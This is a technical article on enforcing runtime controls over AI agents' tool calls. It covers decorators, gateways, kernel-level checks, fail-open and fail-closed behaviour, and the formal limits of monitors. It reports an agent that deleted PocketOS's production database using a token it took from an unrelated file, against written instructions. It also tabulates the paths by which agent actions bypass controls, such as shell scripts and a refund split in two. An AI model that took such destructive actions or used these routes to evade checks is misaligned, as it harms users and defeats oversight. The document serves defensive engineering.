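Checks on messages also don't authorise tool calls. AWS's security blog points out that checks around a model don't examine a tool's parameters between the model's decision to call the tool and the tool's execution. Arcjet, a company that sells runtime checks for agents, gives the example of a team that adds an input guardrail but finds that `refund_order` still ran, because the guardrail screened the incoming text and no check applied to the refund. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that input guardrails start alongside the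 agent by default, so tools may already have run by the time a guardrail rejects the input. The developer can change a setting to make the agent wait.

Tool guardrails are the closest equivalent to a control decorator. A developer attaches them to a function tool, meaning a tool defined as a function in the program's own code, and they run every time an agent uses that tool. For other kinds of call, coverage varies:

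| What the model requests | Do tool guardrails run? |
|---|---|
| A function tool with guardrails | Yes, before or after the call, or both |
| A tool from a local MCP server | Only if the developer configures guardrails for it |
| A handoff to another agent | No |
| A hosted tool, such as web search or the code interpreter | No |
| A built-in tool that operates the computer, runs shell commands or applies file changes | No |
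| Another agent, used as a tool | The SDK has no direct setting for this |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools that other programs provide. The entry for local MCP servers comes from Arcjet, which reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026. The Python edition of *Guardrails* names the hosted tools. The model receives a handoff in much the same form as a function tool, so the two are easy to confuse. However, the SDK runs handoffs through separate code, as OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the guide, explains.

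A developer who wants to check calls to another agent can write an ordinary function tool that runs that agent and attach a guardrail to it. The guardrail would check the request to the second agent, but each of that agent's tools would still need its own check.

Another mechanism in the SDK reaches further, letting a developer require a person to approve a tool call. The run pauses until the person answers. OpenAI recommends this for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, among others. It also works when the tool belongs to an agent further along the chain or to an agent that another agent uses as a tool. The shop could therefore require approval for the billing agent's refunds, but the developer would still have to turn this on for that tool.

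Buying a separate product doesn't necessarily close these gaps. Arcjet says its adapter for the SDK doesn't cover hosted tools, MCP servers, handoffs, agents used as tools, or computer and shell tools. In Python, the adapter attaches to function tools as one of OpenAI's tool guardrails, so it can't check calls that skip the guardrail code.

For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. In the shop, that tool is the function that contacts the payment provider. If both agents use it, the check applies no matter which of them decides to pay.

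### Code that the developer cannot decorate

A developer can decorate a function at its definition only if they can edit its source code. If the function comes from a Python library, the developer can write a small wrapper function that calls it and decorate the wrapper. The shop's `issue_refund` is already such a wrapper for `payments.refund`.

Developers may not be able to add `@control()` to a finished product. Branconier and Bhavsar's *How to Use Cursor Without Deleting Your GitHub Repos* discusses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can create branches, merge changes and push files to a team's code on GitHub through an MCP server. A team can't add `@control()` to Cursor's own code. Cursor does have a list of the tools its agent may use, but each developer keeps their own copy on their own machine.

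Branconier and Bhavsar, writing for Galileo, use a hook instead, which is a point where Cursor runs a command supplied by the team. Before each MCP call, Cursor passes the details to a script, which sends them to the Agent Control server and returns "allow" or "deny". Cursor doesn't make the call if the answer is "deny". In their example, the agent may read files and list proposed changes but may not push files, delete them or merge changes. A control that named only those three operations would still let the agent create a branch, so the list needs as much care as any other scope.

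The hook runs only before MCP calls and does not cover a shell command that changes the same files, so their claim that it gives a team "total control over what the agent can do with external tools" is too strong. The team also has to add the hook to every relevant repository (the folder that holds a project's code), and each developer has to set the server's address. A repository without the hook is much like a function without a decorator, but there are usually fewer repositories than functions, so the team has fewer places to forget.

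### How many gaps to expect

Each function that needs a decorator gives a developer another chance to forget one. Sheth describes a company with fifty agents built by many teams. If each agent has 12 such functions, the company has 600. Assuming, without measured data, that developers miss each function with a probability of 1%, six functions would lack a decorator on average.

With n functions and a chance p of missing each one, the expected number of gaps is n × p. Here that is 600 × 0.01, or six. If the omissions are independent, meaning that missing one function makes it no more or less likely that a developer misses another, the chance of having no gaps is

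(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24%. The company can be almost certain that it has at least one unprotected function.

An agent with 12 functions has a 0.99¹², or about 89%, chance of having no gaps, so most teams would inspect their own agent and correctly report that they had found nothing wrong. For the whole company to have a 95% chance of no gaps, its developers could miss only about one function in 11,700, which is unlikely if they add decorators by hand.

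In practice, omissions are rarely independent, because one mistake can affect many tools. One developer may write all the tools for an agent without knowing about the decorator, and another may copy a template that has the decorators in the wrong order. OpenAI warns that programs built with its Agents SDK do not inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. A team that assumes they do could leave every sensitive tool in its program without a check.

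Clustering makes a company much more likely to have no unprotected functions, but increases the average number when there are any. In the extreme case, developers protect either all 12 functions of an agent or none of them, and miss 1% of agents. The expected number of unprotected functions is still six, because that calculation doesn't require independence. But the chance of having none rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the company has about 15 unprotected functions on average, because at least one whole agent has no checks.

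A count of functions also gives every omission equal weight. Developers probably take more care over a function that clearly pays out money, which should reduce the number of dangerous gaps. They may take less care over one like `update_customer`, whose danger is less obvious. In both calculations an omission goes unnoticed, but a system that refused to run undecorated tools would raise an error.

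### Missing checks in ordinary software

No comparable count of forgotten checks exists for agents, but they are a common problem in other software. Web developers also often protect functions with decorators, such as `permission_required` in the Python framework Django, and can forget to add one.

The American non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure. Its entry CWE-862, "missing authorization", covers programs that carry out an action without checking whether the requester may perform it. This mistake ranks fourth in MITRE's latest annual list, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from ninth the year before. "Incorrect authorization", where a program makes the check but gets it wrong, ranks 17th.

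The ranking draws on 39,080 public records of individual flaws, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), and reflects both how common and how severe each weakness is. The records describe flaws that someone found and reported, so they don't show what share of functions lacks a check and can't confirm the 1% in the arithmetic above. The jump from ninth to fourth is weaker evidence than the high rank itself, because four of the 25 entries have no rank for the previous year, which suggests MITRE changed how it sorts the records.

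The list also gives the number of flaws of each kind in a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue has none for missing authorization, four for incorrect authorization, and 20 for a flaw that lets attackers run operating-system commands. Missing checks may therefore be common without being the flaws that attackers use most. But an agent can do harm through an unchecked function without any attacker, as when the model set a customer's credit to $900 to settle a complaint.

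## Actions that take effect outside the wrapped functions

A shell tool takes a line of text and passes it to the operating system, which runs whatever programs the line names. Suppose the shop gives its support agent such a tool, so that the agent can run the maintenance scripts its staff already use:

```python
@control()
async def run_shell(command):
    process = await asyncio.create_subprocess_shell(command)
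    return await process.wait()
```

The decorator is in place and the harness calls the wrapper. Years earlier, a member of staff wrote a script called `settle_complaints.py`, which refunds every order with a complaint older than 30 days:

```python
for order in complaints_older_than(days=30):
    payments.refund(order.id, order.price)
```

A customer asks what happened to her complaint from last month. The model requests `run_shell` with the command `python settle_complaints.py`. The wrapper sends the command to the Agent Control server, where the refund control finds no amount in it, so the command runs. The script then issues refunds for every old complaint, including $900 for a television.

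### What the command leaves out

No rule about amounts could have caught this, because the command doesn't contain an amount. The script looks up the prices after the check has finished, so the same command may pay out nothing one day and $5,000 another.

The decorator on `issue_refund` doesn't help either, because the script runs as a separate Python program and calls `payments.refund` directly. A new program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so the script can use the shop's payment password if it is stored there.

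An evaluator could read the script before allowing the command. It would find the call to `payments.refund` but not the amounts, and it would also have to check every other file and program the script uses. The administrator could instead allow only a short list of commands, but that would have stopped the refunds only if someone had read `settle_complaints.py` and left it off the list.

Programming agents run into the same problem constantly, because much of their work is writing and running scripts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes `git commit` into a script and runs the script later. A check that looks for `git commit` among the requested commands finds only the script's name.

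### Fifteen paths from the model to an effect

An agent can bypass a wrapped function in several ways, including by running shell commands. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and presents a program of the same name that measures which of an agent's actions a control checks.

Two of the paths stay within the harness's process. A tool function may work purely in memory, like one that formats a date, or the harness's code may call the operating system directly, for example to write a file. Three more involve other programs. The harness can start a program and wait for it to finish, as `run_shell` does, or leave it running in the background after the call returns. It can also give a scheduler a task to run later.

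Programs can reach the network by opening a connection themselves or by sending a request to a helper program on the same machine, which may forward it. Four paths go through tool servers, such as MCP servers. The harness can call them over HTTP, through input and output pipes to a server it started, or through another local channel. A tool's code can also call a tool server directly, without going through the harness.

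The remaining four are less obvious:

- The agent passes work to another agent.
- The harness acts on the model's text without any tool call. Aider, a programming assistant, does this when it reads file changes out of a reply and applies them.
- The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call, such as a document.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness, for example to have the model write something.

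Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list in discussion with two language models, each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's proposals. This is a reasonable way to collect paths, but it can't prove that none is missing. The decorated function `issue_refund` doesn't fit neatly into the categories. The harness calls it as a tool, but its effect is a payment, so it is neither purely in-memory nor an operation that happens without a tool call. Its wrapper checks the refund however the function is categorized.

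### Eight placements for a control

Toyoda and colleagues compare these eight arrangements:

1. There is no control.
2. A gateway, a proxy that inspects the traffic passing through it, stands in front of the tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP.
3. The same gateway is in place, and a network filter blocks other outgoing connections.
4. The filter remains, and the gateway also handles calls to local tool servers.
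5. The harness applies its own permission rules to tool calls.
6. The harness's permission rules work together with a gateway for HTTP tool servers.
7. A policy engine inside the agent's process checks tool calls as the harness sends them out.
8. A control runs in the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the part that a program must ask whenever it wants to open a file, start another program or use the network.

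An action counts as checked if it passes through the control's enforcement point. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as the network filter, blocks it. If neither happens, the action has bypassed the control. For some combinations, the outcome depends on how a company has connected the parts.

Toyoda and colleagues worked out the outcome for each path and placement by analysis. These are their results for two of the gateway arrangements, the in-process policy engine and the kernel:

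| Path | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Gateway for all tool servers, with network filter | In-process engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool function that works only in memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness's code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
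| Program left running in the background | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Task given to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request through a local helper program | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server through pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
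| Tool server through another local channel | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server called from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Work passed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Model's text acted on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Other request to a tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
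| Request from a tool server to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

Five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel: direct operations by the harness's code, background programs, scheduled tasks, requests through a local helper, and requests from a tool server to the harness. The kernel column shows the most that a control in the kernel could check. A product checks an operation only if it has a hook there, meaning a point where the kernel runs the product's code.

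A control decorator is most similar to the in-process engine, which checks five of the 15 paths. The shop's shell command falls under two rows in that engine's column. The launch counts as checked because the harness starts the script and waits for it. The connection that the script then opens to the payment provider counts as bypassed. A company that read only the row for started programs would wrongly believe the refunds were covered.

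Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products by placement, relying mostly on documentation and source code. Gateways are the largest group, and FORGE is one of the in-process engines. They found only one product that enforces policies in the kernel, ActPlane by Zheng and colleagues.

### Comparing the control's log with the kernel's record

A control's log has no entry for an action the control missed, so guardscope compares the log with a second record made by Tracee, a separate program that monitors operations in the kernel.

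Every run used the same 15 test actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. Seven were calls to tool servers, over HTTP or through pipes. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or opened network connections. The test program fed the actions to a real harness from a fixed script, so no language model could vary them.

Before each measurement, the test program sent an action that the policy had to deny. It continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that misses everything.

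Guardscope then compared the control's log with the kernel's record. An action counted as checked if the control had logged a decision to allow it and the kernel's record confirmed that it happened. A denial counted only if the kernel's record showed no trace of the action. An action that appeared in the kernel's record without a decision in the log had bypassed the control. The kernel doesn't record which tool call an operation belongs to, so guardscope identified these actions by their targets, which the test had fixed in advance.

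Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the Pi harness. They repeated the HTTP gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts. They used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for most of the gateway tests and ActPlane for the kernel.

### Eight of fifteen actions without a check

The gateway for HTTP tool servers logged decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Adding the network filter blocked the two direct network connections, as the kernel's record confirmed. Routing local tool servers through the gateway also brought calls made through pipes under control.

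Together, the harness's own permission rules and a gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect without any policy evaluation in every run. The gateway gave the policy more information about calls the harness was already checking, but it didn't cover any additional test actions.

From this and the matrix, Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements above the kernel adds information but not coverage. This must be true for the five paths that bypass all of those placements, but it is too strong for the others. When one tool's code calls a tool server, an in-process engine can't check the inner call, but a gateway can if the developer routes the call through it. A company that uses both could therefore cover a path that the engine alone would miss.

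ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight. The ones it checked were mostly those the decorators missed, and vice versa. It allowed six of the seven and stopped the other by killing a program as it started. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls, which none of its hooks covered, and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection. ActPlane's documentation acknowledges the gap in its hooks that let the UDP message through.

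Together, the harness's permission rules and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, missing only the UDP message, if each had behaved as it did separately. Toyoda and colleagues did not test that pair together, but they recommend combining controls at different layers.

The results for started programs appear to contradict the matrix. According to the matrix, the in-process engine checks a program that the harness starts and waits for, but in the tests, starting a program bypassed both the engine and the harness's permission rules. The test programs probably did not start through a tool call. The 15 actions cover only HTTP tool calls, tool calls through pipes, direct network connections, and direct operations by the harness's code. The program starts must therefore belong to the last group, in which code asks the operating system to start a program and the control receives no call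 to inspect. Toyoda and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but it is the only reading under which their matrix and measurements agree.

The other 11 paths, including four of the five that bypass everything above the kernel, have no test action, so their matrix entries are based only on analysis. Guardscope can also count an action as "checked" when the control made the wrong decision. An $800 refund counts as checked whether the policy blocks it or allows every refund. A single killed program is also weak evidence of how reliably ActPlane stops actions.

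Toyoda and colleagues did not test Agent Control, so the numbers don't directly describe its decorator. Its wrapper should miss what the in-process engine misses, since it too runs only when the program calls a particular function. Agent Control does have one advantage, because its wrapper sends both a tool's name and its argument values to the server. The tested kind of in-process engine can inspect the values but not the name.

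### The kernel's view of a refund

A control that covers more routes usually has less information about each action. When the model requests a $900 refund through `issue_refund`, the wrapper receives the order number and the amount as separate, labelled values. A gateway in front of a refund server would receive much the same. A control in the kernel would record that a process with a given ID connected to the payment provider's address and sent data. The hooks that guardscope considers don't give the control the content of that data, which is normally encrypted by then anyway. A $900 refund, an $80 refund and a request for the current exchange rate could all produce the same record.

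Kernel records also include the files and connections that every other program on the machine opens. The records don't show which operations belong to the agent, so a control has to infer this. A gateway doesn't have this problem because only the agent's traffic passes through it.

ActPlane makes up for some of the missing information by keeping track of where each process and file came from. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. A rule for the shop might look roughly like this:

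```text
source SHELL = exec "sh"
rule refunds-through-tool-only:
  block connect "payment-provider" if SHELL
  because "Use the issue_refund tool for refunds."
```

When `run_shell` starts a shell, ActPlane attaches the label `SHELL` to the new process. The shell starts Python to run `settle_complaints.py`, and the Python process inherits the label. When the script tries to contact the payment provider, ActPlane finds the label, refuses the connection and records the reason so the harness can give it to the model. The harness's process doesn't have the label, so `issue_refund` still works. The rule can't compare $900 with $500, but it forces refunds through `issue_refund`, whose wrapper can.

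Labels can spread too far, a problem Zheng and colleagues call over-tainting. A process that reads a labelled file also gets the label, and ActPlane never removes it automatically. If the script writes a report and the harness reads it, the harness becomes labelled and the shop's ordinary $80 refunds stop working. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process without the inherited labels. For the shop, that would mean restarting the harness or handling the report elsewhere.

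The same tracking lets ActPlane enforce rules about order. A software team may require its agent to run the tests before it commits a change. ActPlane can record that the agent edited a file, that a test command then finished successfully, and that no further edits followed. A decorator on a shell tool would need a separate record of past commands to enforce this rule, and would still miss an edit made by a script.

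ActPlane is also closer to tamper-proof than a Python wrapper. An administrator loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself but can't weaken the ones it inherited. This protection depends on the kernel not being compromised.

### How well ActPlane detected violations

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three controls that inspect tool calls. The first used a language model to judge each call, the second searched for text patterns, and the third tracked data flow between tools. The test covered 38 rules, such as a ban on deleting data, taken from the instruction files of 15 software projects.

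For each rule, a programming agent produced five recorded work sessions. It followed the rule in two and broke it in the other three, once directly through a tool call, once through a script, and once through a file that looked harmless. That made 190 sessions, 114 of them with a violation.

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three tool-call controls detected between 34% and 40%. All four performed about equally well on direct violations. Almost all of the difference came from the scripts and the harmless-looking files, and the tool-call controls scored close to zero on the files.

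ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that complied with the rules, or about 24%. In 17 of these, the language model that translated the English rule had made it too broad. The tool-call controls interfered wrongly in 24 to 28 sessions, so none of the four would be comfortable to use as tested.

When ActPlane detected a violation and gave the agent the reason for the refusal, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of cases. With a version that returned only a generic refusal, the agent complied in 31.4%, perhaps because it is hard to correct an action without knowing which rule the action broke.

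Zheng and colleagues used only rules that can be enforced at the operating-system level, which favoured ActPlane. Such rules made up 45% of the policies they found in the instruction files of 64 projects. Most of the rest concerned file contents, such as a preferred coding style, or how the agent should reason and communicate. A language model judged the outcome of each session, though the researchers agreed with it in every case they reviewed by hand.

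The choice of actions also explains why ActPlane detected three quarters of violations in one study but missed eight of 15 actions in the other. Zheng and colleagues mostly tested commands and file changes, which ActPlane has hooks for, while nearly half of guardscope's actions were calls to tool servers. The two studies also used different setups. Some of ActPlane's hooks can block an operation before it happens, while others, called tracepoints, can only observe it or kill the process afterwards. Toyoda and colleagues ran ActPlane in tracepoint mode, on a Linux kernel version they chose because ActPlane failed to load on two others.

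Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on office work, which is closer to the shop's situation, using 361 tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark. Completing these tasks requires something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of the tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these unsafe actions (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

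Some of the 28 failures involved chat messages or the contents of files. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service, where ActPlane had no hook. A refund also happens inside a separate service, the payment provider. A kernel control on the shop's machine can block the connection, but it can't detect what the provider does with a request once the connection is open.

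The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, a replayed agent session took 1.9% longer than without ActPlane. Compiling the Linux kernel, which opens files and starts programs almost continuously, had the largest slowdown, at 8.4%. No rule matched during these measurements, so they exclude the time needed to handle a violation. With 100 rules, opening a file took about 13 microseconds instead of less than one, which is still far less than a request to an Agent Control server takes.

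### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026, Cursor's built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent found that a set of credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. It took an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete live data. The agent had been instructed in writing not to run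 destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but this did not stop it from deleting the volume.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent the deletion straight to Railway's programming interface (API). Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but this safeguard did not cover the API, which deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the data.

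The incident shows how differently the various checks would have treated the same action, though neither account mentions a control decorator, so it doesn't show one failing. The Cursor hook that Branconier and Bhavsar describe runs only before MCP calls, so it would not have run when the agent used `curl`, a command that sends a request over the network. A check on shell commands would have had a better chance of catching the deletion here than with the shop's script, because the command's text contained the name of the deletion operation. Someone would still have had to write a rule for that operation before giving the agent a job on the staging environment.

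A kernel control would have recorded a connection to Railway, but the record would have looked the same if the agent had been adding a domain. The control could have done more by labelling the file that contained the token and blocking outside connections by any process that had read it. That rule would need an exception for the harness's connection to its own model, or the agent would stop working as soon as it opened the file.

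Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived access without a token on disk. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that could be true only of an agent with no other way to reach the API. PocketOS's agent had a shell and a token that gave access to the whole account.

Railway also changed its API so that volumes deleted through it remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already were (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The recovery period applies whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request, and whether or not any check ran on the machine that sent it.

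## When a call is checked and the harmful action still goes ahead

A check can run on every refund a shop pays and still let a bad one through. It may fail to finish, apply an outdated rule or misread the data. Several calls can also cause harm together even if each is acceptable by itself.

### When the check cannot finish

If the model requests a $900 refund and the evaluator crashes before it compares 900 with 500, the wrapper has no verdict. A fail-open system then lets the call through, and a fail-closed system refuses it.

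Microsoft's policy engine for agents fails closed, so after any unhandled error it denies the action, logs the details and marks the audit entry as an error. No setting changes this. *ADR 0013* (2026), a Microsoft design decision dated 10 April, gives as its main reason that an attacker who can make a check crash, for instance by sending malformed data or exhausting the server's resources, could switch off every control in a fail-open system. The runtime in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* gives such refusals a reason code that policies may not use, so the harness can distinguish a crash from a broken rule.

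Microsoft says operators can trust that an approval means the engine evaluated the rules. But a renamed argument causes no error, so the rules may have had nothing to check.

Failing closed makes the system less available. Microsoft accepts that a faulty rule or a misconfigured server will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it. It argues that people notice blocked actions at once, whereas a fail-open error can stay hidden. This argument is strongest for configuration mistakes, because a brief network failure leaves nothing to correct and the shop's customers still have to wait for their money.

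The shop can estimate which choice costs less during an outage. Let v be the share of refund requests that break the rule, L the average loss from paying one of them, and D the cost of delaying a legitimate refund. Failing open is cheaper only if

v × L < (1 − v) × D.

With invented figures of 2% for v, $400 for L and $5 for D, failing open costs $8 per request and failing closed costs $4.90. This assumes that outages are independent of the requests. If an attacker causes the failure to get a refund, v is close to 1 and failing open is much worse.

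By the same calculation, failing open may be better for a tool that can do little harm. In the *Fail-closed behavior guide* for AegisAgent, a small project, the decorator refuses every tool call when it can't reach its server, and only low-risk reads can continue during some failures. Assay, another small project, blocks by default but lets developers allow actions when availability matters more than enforcement. Bulwark, a Python package, allows the action by default and marks the verdict `degraded`, which means that the verdict wasn't based on a policy. Two decorators that look alike in source code can therefore behave in opposite ways during the same outage.

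### Agent Control's proposal for failed checks

In Agent Control, whether a failed check blocks the call can depend on the evaluator. According to issue 199, which proposes changing this, the engine blocks the call when a deny control's evaluator reports an error. But three add-on evaluators, for services from Cisco, Galileo and Yelp, have their own failure setting, which defaults to "allow". With that default, the Galileo and Yelp evaluators report a crash as an ordinary "no match", so the engine receives no error and the call goes ahead.

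The proposal removes these settings and adds one called `on_evaluation_error` to each control, with fail-closed as the default:

| What the control does on a match | After an error, if set to fail open | After an error, if set to fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Record the error and continue | Deny |
| Steer | Record the error and continue | Deny |
| Observe (only record the match) | Record the error and continue | Record the error and continue |

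When a steer control fails closed, it denies the call, because a failed evaluation produces no reliable guidance for the model. A control that fails open still lists the failure as an error, so staff can find the calls it didn't check.

The proposal also changes how the engine combines several tests. At present, an error in one test stops the engine from evaluating the rest of an "and" or an "or". Suppose a control blocks an email if either an online service or a regular expression finds a card number in it. If the online service times out, the engine never runs the regular expression, and a control set to fail open lets the email through even when the regular expression would have matched. Under the proposal, the engine would still run the regular expression and block the email if it matches.

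Finishing the evaluation can also reduce the number of calls that a fail-closed control blocks unnecessarily. Suppose a rule blocks refunds above $500 for products that are not on the recall list, and the lookup in that list fails. An $80 refund goes ahead because it can't match the rule, whatever the list contains. The result for an $800 refund depends on the list, so the engine reports an error and a fail-closed control refuses the payment.

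The migration would make an existing control fail closed only if at least one of its evaluators has an explicit "deny" setting. This would preserve the current behaviour of the three add-on evaluators. If the rule is read literally, it would also make controls that use only built-in evaluators fail open, although the engine currently blocks when those evaluators return errors.

The issue is only a proposal. Agent Control's short description of version 7.7.0 mentions enforcement on the server or locally, but not the new setting. A developer can check what the installed version does by making an evaluator fail on purpose.

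The new setting would cover failures during an evaluation, such as an evaluator that crashes or times out. If the server doesn't respond, the wrapper receives no instruction and needs its own rule. Agent Control's client waits up to 30 seconds by default, so an agent that waited that long for each of 12 checks would lose six minutes, even if every call then went ahead.

### When the rule is out of date

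When the shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300, the new limit has to reach the program that checks refunds against it. Strands Agents and Agent Control both advertise that a company can change its rules without redeploying its agents, but whether the next call follows the new rule depends on where the rule is evaluated.

When a limit changes, a server that evaluates the control can apply the new limit to the next request. If the agent's own process evaluates the control instead, it uses a stored copy, which the package replaces every 60 seconds by default. The change then takes 30 seconds on average to reach an agent, and up to a minute. If 50 agents refresh at unrelated times, the last one gets the new limit after about 59 seconds on average. Until then, one agent may issue a $400 refund that another would refuse.

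A failed refresh can prolong this indefinitely. In version 6.5.0 of the package, released on 6 March 2026 (PyPI, 2026), the agent keeps its previous copy when a refresh fails. If its access key expires, for example, the agent could keep paying $400 refunds for days. The package's reference lists no maximum age for the copy. A developer can also turn off background updates by setting the refresh interval to zero.

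Keeping the old controls is safer than dropping them, though the reference calls this "fail-open behavior". The harm depends on what changed. If the shop raised its limit from $500 to $700, an agent with the old copy would refuse a valid $600 refund. The most dangerous case is probably when an administrator has just created a control in response to an incident, because the old copy doesn't contain it.

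If a control must take effect at once, the shop can have the server evaluate it, but refunds will then depend on the server being available. Or a developer could stop the refund function from running when its copy of the rules is more than, say, ten minutes old. Refunds would then continue through short network failures but stop during a long one.

### When the evaluator misreads the data

Suppose the shop checks its emails for US social security numbers with a regular expression that expects hyphens:

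```python
pattern = r"\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b"

re.search(pattern, "SSN: 123-45-6789")   # match
re.search(pattern, "SSN: 123 45 6789")   # no match
re.search(pattern, "SSN: 123456789")     # no match
```

If the shop's database stores the numbers without hyphens, the model may copy them into an email in that form. The control runs on every email, finds no match and allows each one to be sent. No error occurs, so a fail-closed setting would not block the emails.

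The developer can make the separators optional with `\b\d{3}[- ]?\d{2}[- ]?\d{4}\b`. This pattern matches all three versions, but it also matches any nine-digit order number, so the control would block ordinary delivery emails. A better check would remove spaces and punctuation from both the email and the customer's actual number, then compare them.

An evaluator based on a language model can recognise a number in many formats, but it makes other mistakes. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) used recorded agent sessions to test Auto Mode, the monitor that reviews commands for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Running on Claude Sonnet 5, Auto Mode missed 29 of 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 155 of 1,590 harmless sessions. With the researchers' own written policy, it blocked 55 harmless sessions but missed 37 attacks. It missed attacks hidden in scripts and could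 give different verdicts on the same session.

### When a later step overrides the verdict

Evaluators that block too much tend to acquire exceptions. The shop might exempt its long-standing customers from the refund limit:

```python
verdict = evaluate(call)
if call.customer_id in TRUSTED_CUSTOMERS:
    verdict = "allow"
log(call, verdict)
```

The exception may be sensible, but the log records only the final verdict. A $900 refund that would have been blocked without the exception produces the same entry as a $900 refund that somebody forgot to write a control for. If a colleague adds the wrong customers to the list, the log won't show the mistake.

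The exception also makes tests of the evaluator misleading. Suppose the evaluator flags 95% of bad refunds, and the exception then lets through a tenth of those. The shop blocks 85.5% of bad refunds (0.95 × 0.9), but a test of the evaluator alone still gives 95%. The test has to include the later steps to measure the real figure.

The log is easy to fix. The program should record the evaluator's verdict, the exception that changed it and the final decision. Staff could then count how often each exception applies and review the large refunds involved, without any change to the shop's policy.

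### Two $400 refunds on one order

In the earlier example, a customer wants $800 back for a table. After the wrapper blocks that refund, the model makes two calls to refund $400 each on the same order. The evaluator checks each call separately against the $500 limit and finds no match, so both refunds go through and the customer receives $800.

If the shop meant the limit to apply to the whole order, the rule has to include earlier refunds:

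new refund + refunds already paid on the order ≤ 500

The first refund passes, because 400 + 0 = 400. The second fails, because 400 + 400 = 800.

The refund total has to persist after the conversation ends, or the customer can get another $400 tomorrow. Every agent that pays refunds has to use the same total. If the harness sends two refund calls at once, both checks may read a total of zero and allow the payment. The program therefore has to reserve the first $400 before it starts the second check, and release the reservation if the payment fails.

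### What a monitor can enforce from the history so far

A check that remembers earlier calls can enforce more rules than one that looks at each call alone, but it still can't enforce every rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which the FORGE and Tether papers both cite, gives the standard account of this limit. A monitor has only the history so far and the action the agent is about to take. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point, after a finite number of actions, and no later action can undo it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property.

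The refund limit on an order is a safety property. It is violated when the total passes $500, and the monitor can refuse the refund that would push the total over that amount.

The rule "every complaint eventually gets a reply" is of a different kind, called a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the reply may still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation. A 24-hour deadline would let it detect one, but a monitor that can only block actions still could not write the reply.

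Sistla and colleagues point out another limit, on rules about several possible runs. The shop may want its emails to one customer to reveal nothing about any other customer. An exact test would run the agent again with different customer records and compare the emails. A monitor follows only one run, so it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing all emails once the agent has read another customer's record. That rule also blocks emails that would have revealed nothing.

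### How FORGE follows influence between events

FORGE stores its record of events as a graph, with an arrow from each event to every later one that it may have influenced. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of logical rules. The shop's limit on an order might look roughly like this:

```text
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount),
           AlreadyPaid(order, total),
           amount + total > 500.
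```

FORGE denies an action if everything to the right of `:-` is true. The shop would supply the total as a fact about the order. A monthly limit would take more work because Datalog has no built-in support for time, so the shop would have to track the dates itself.

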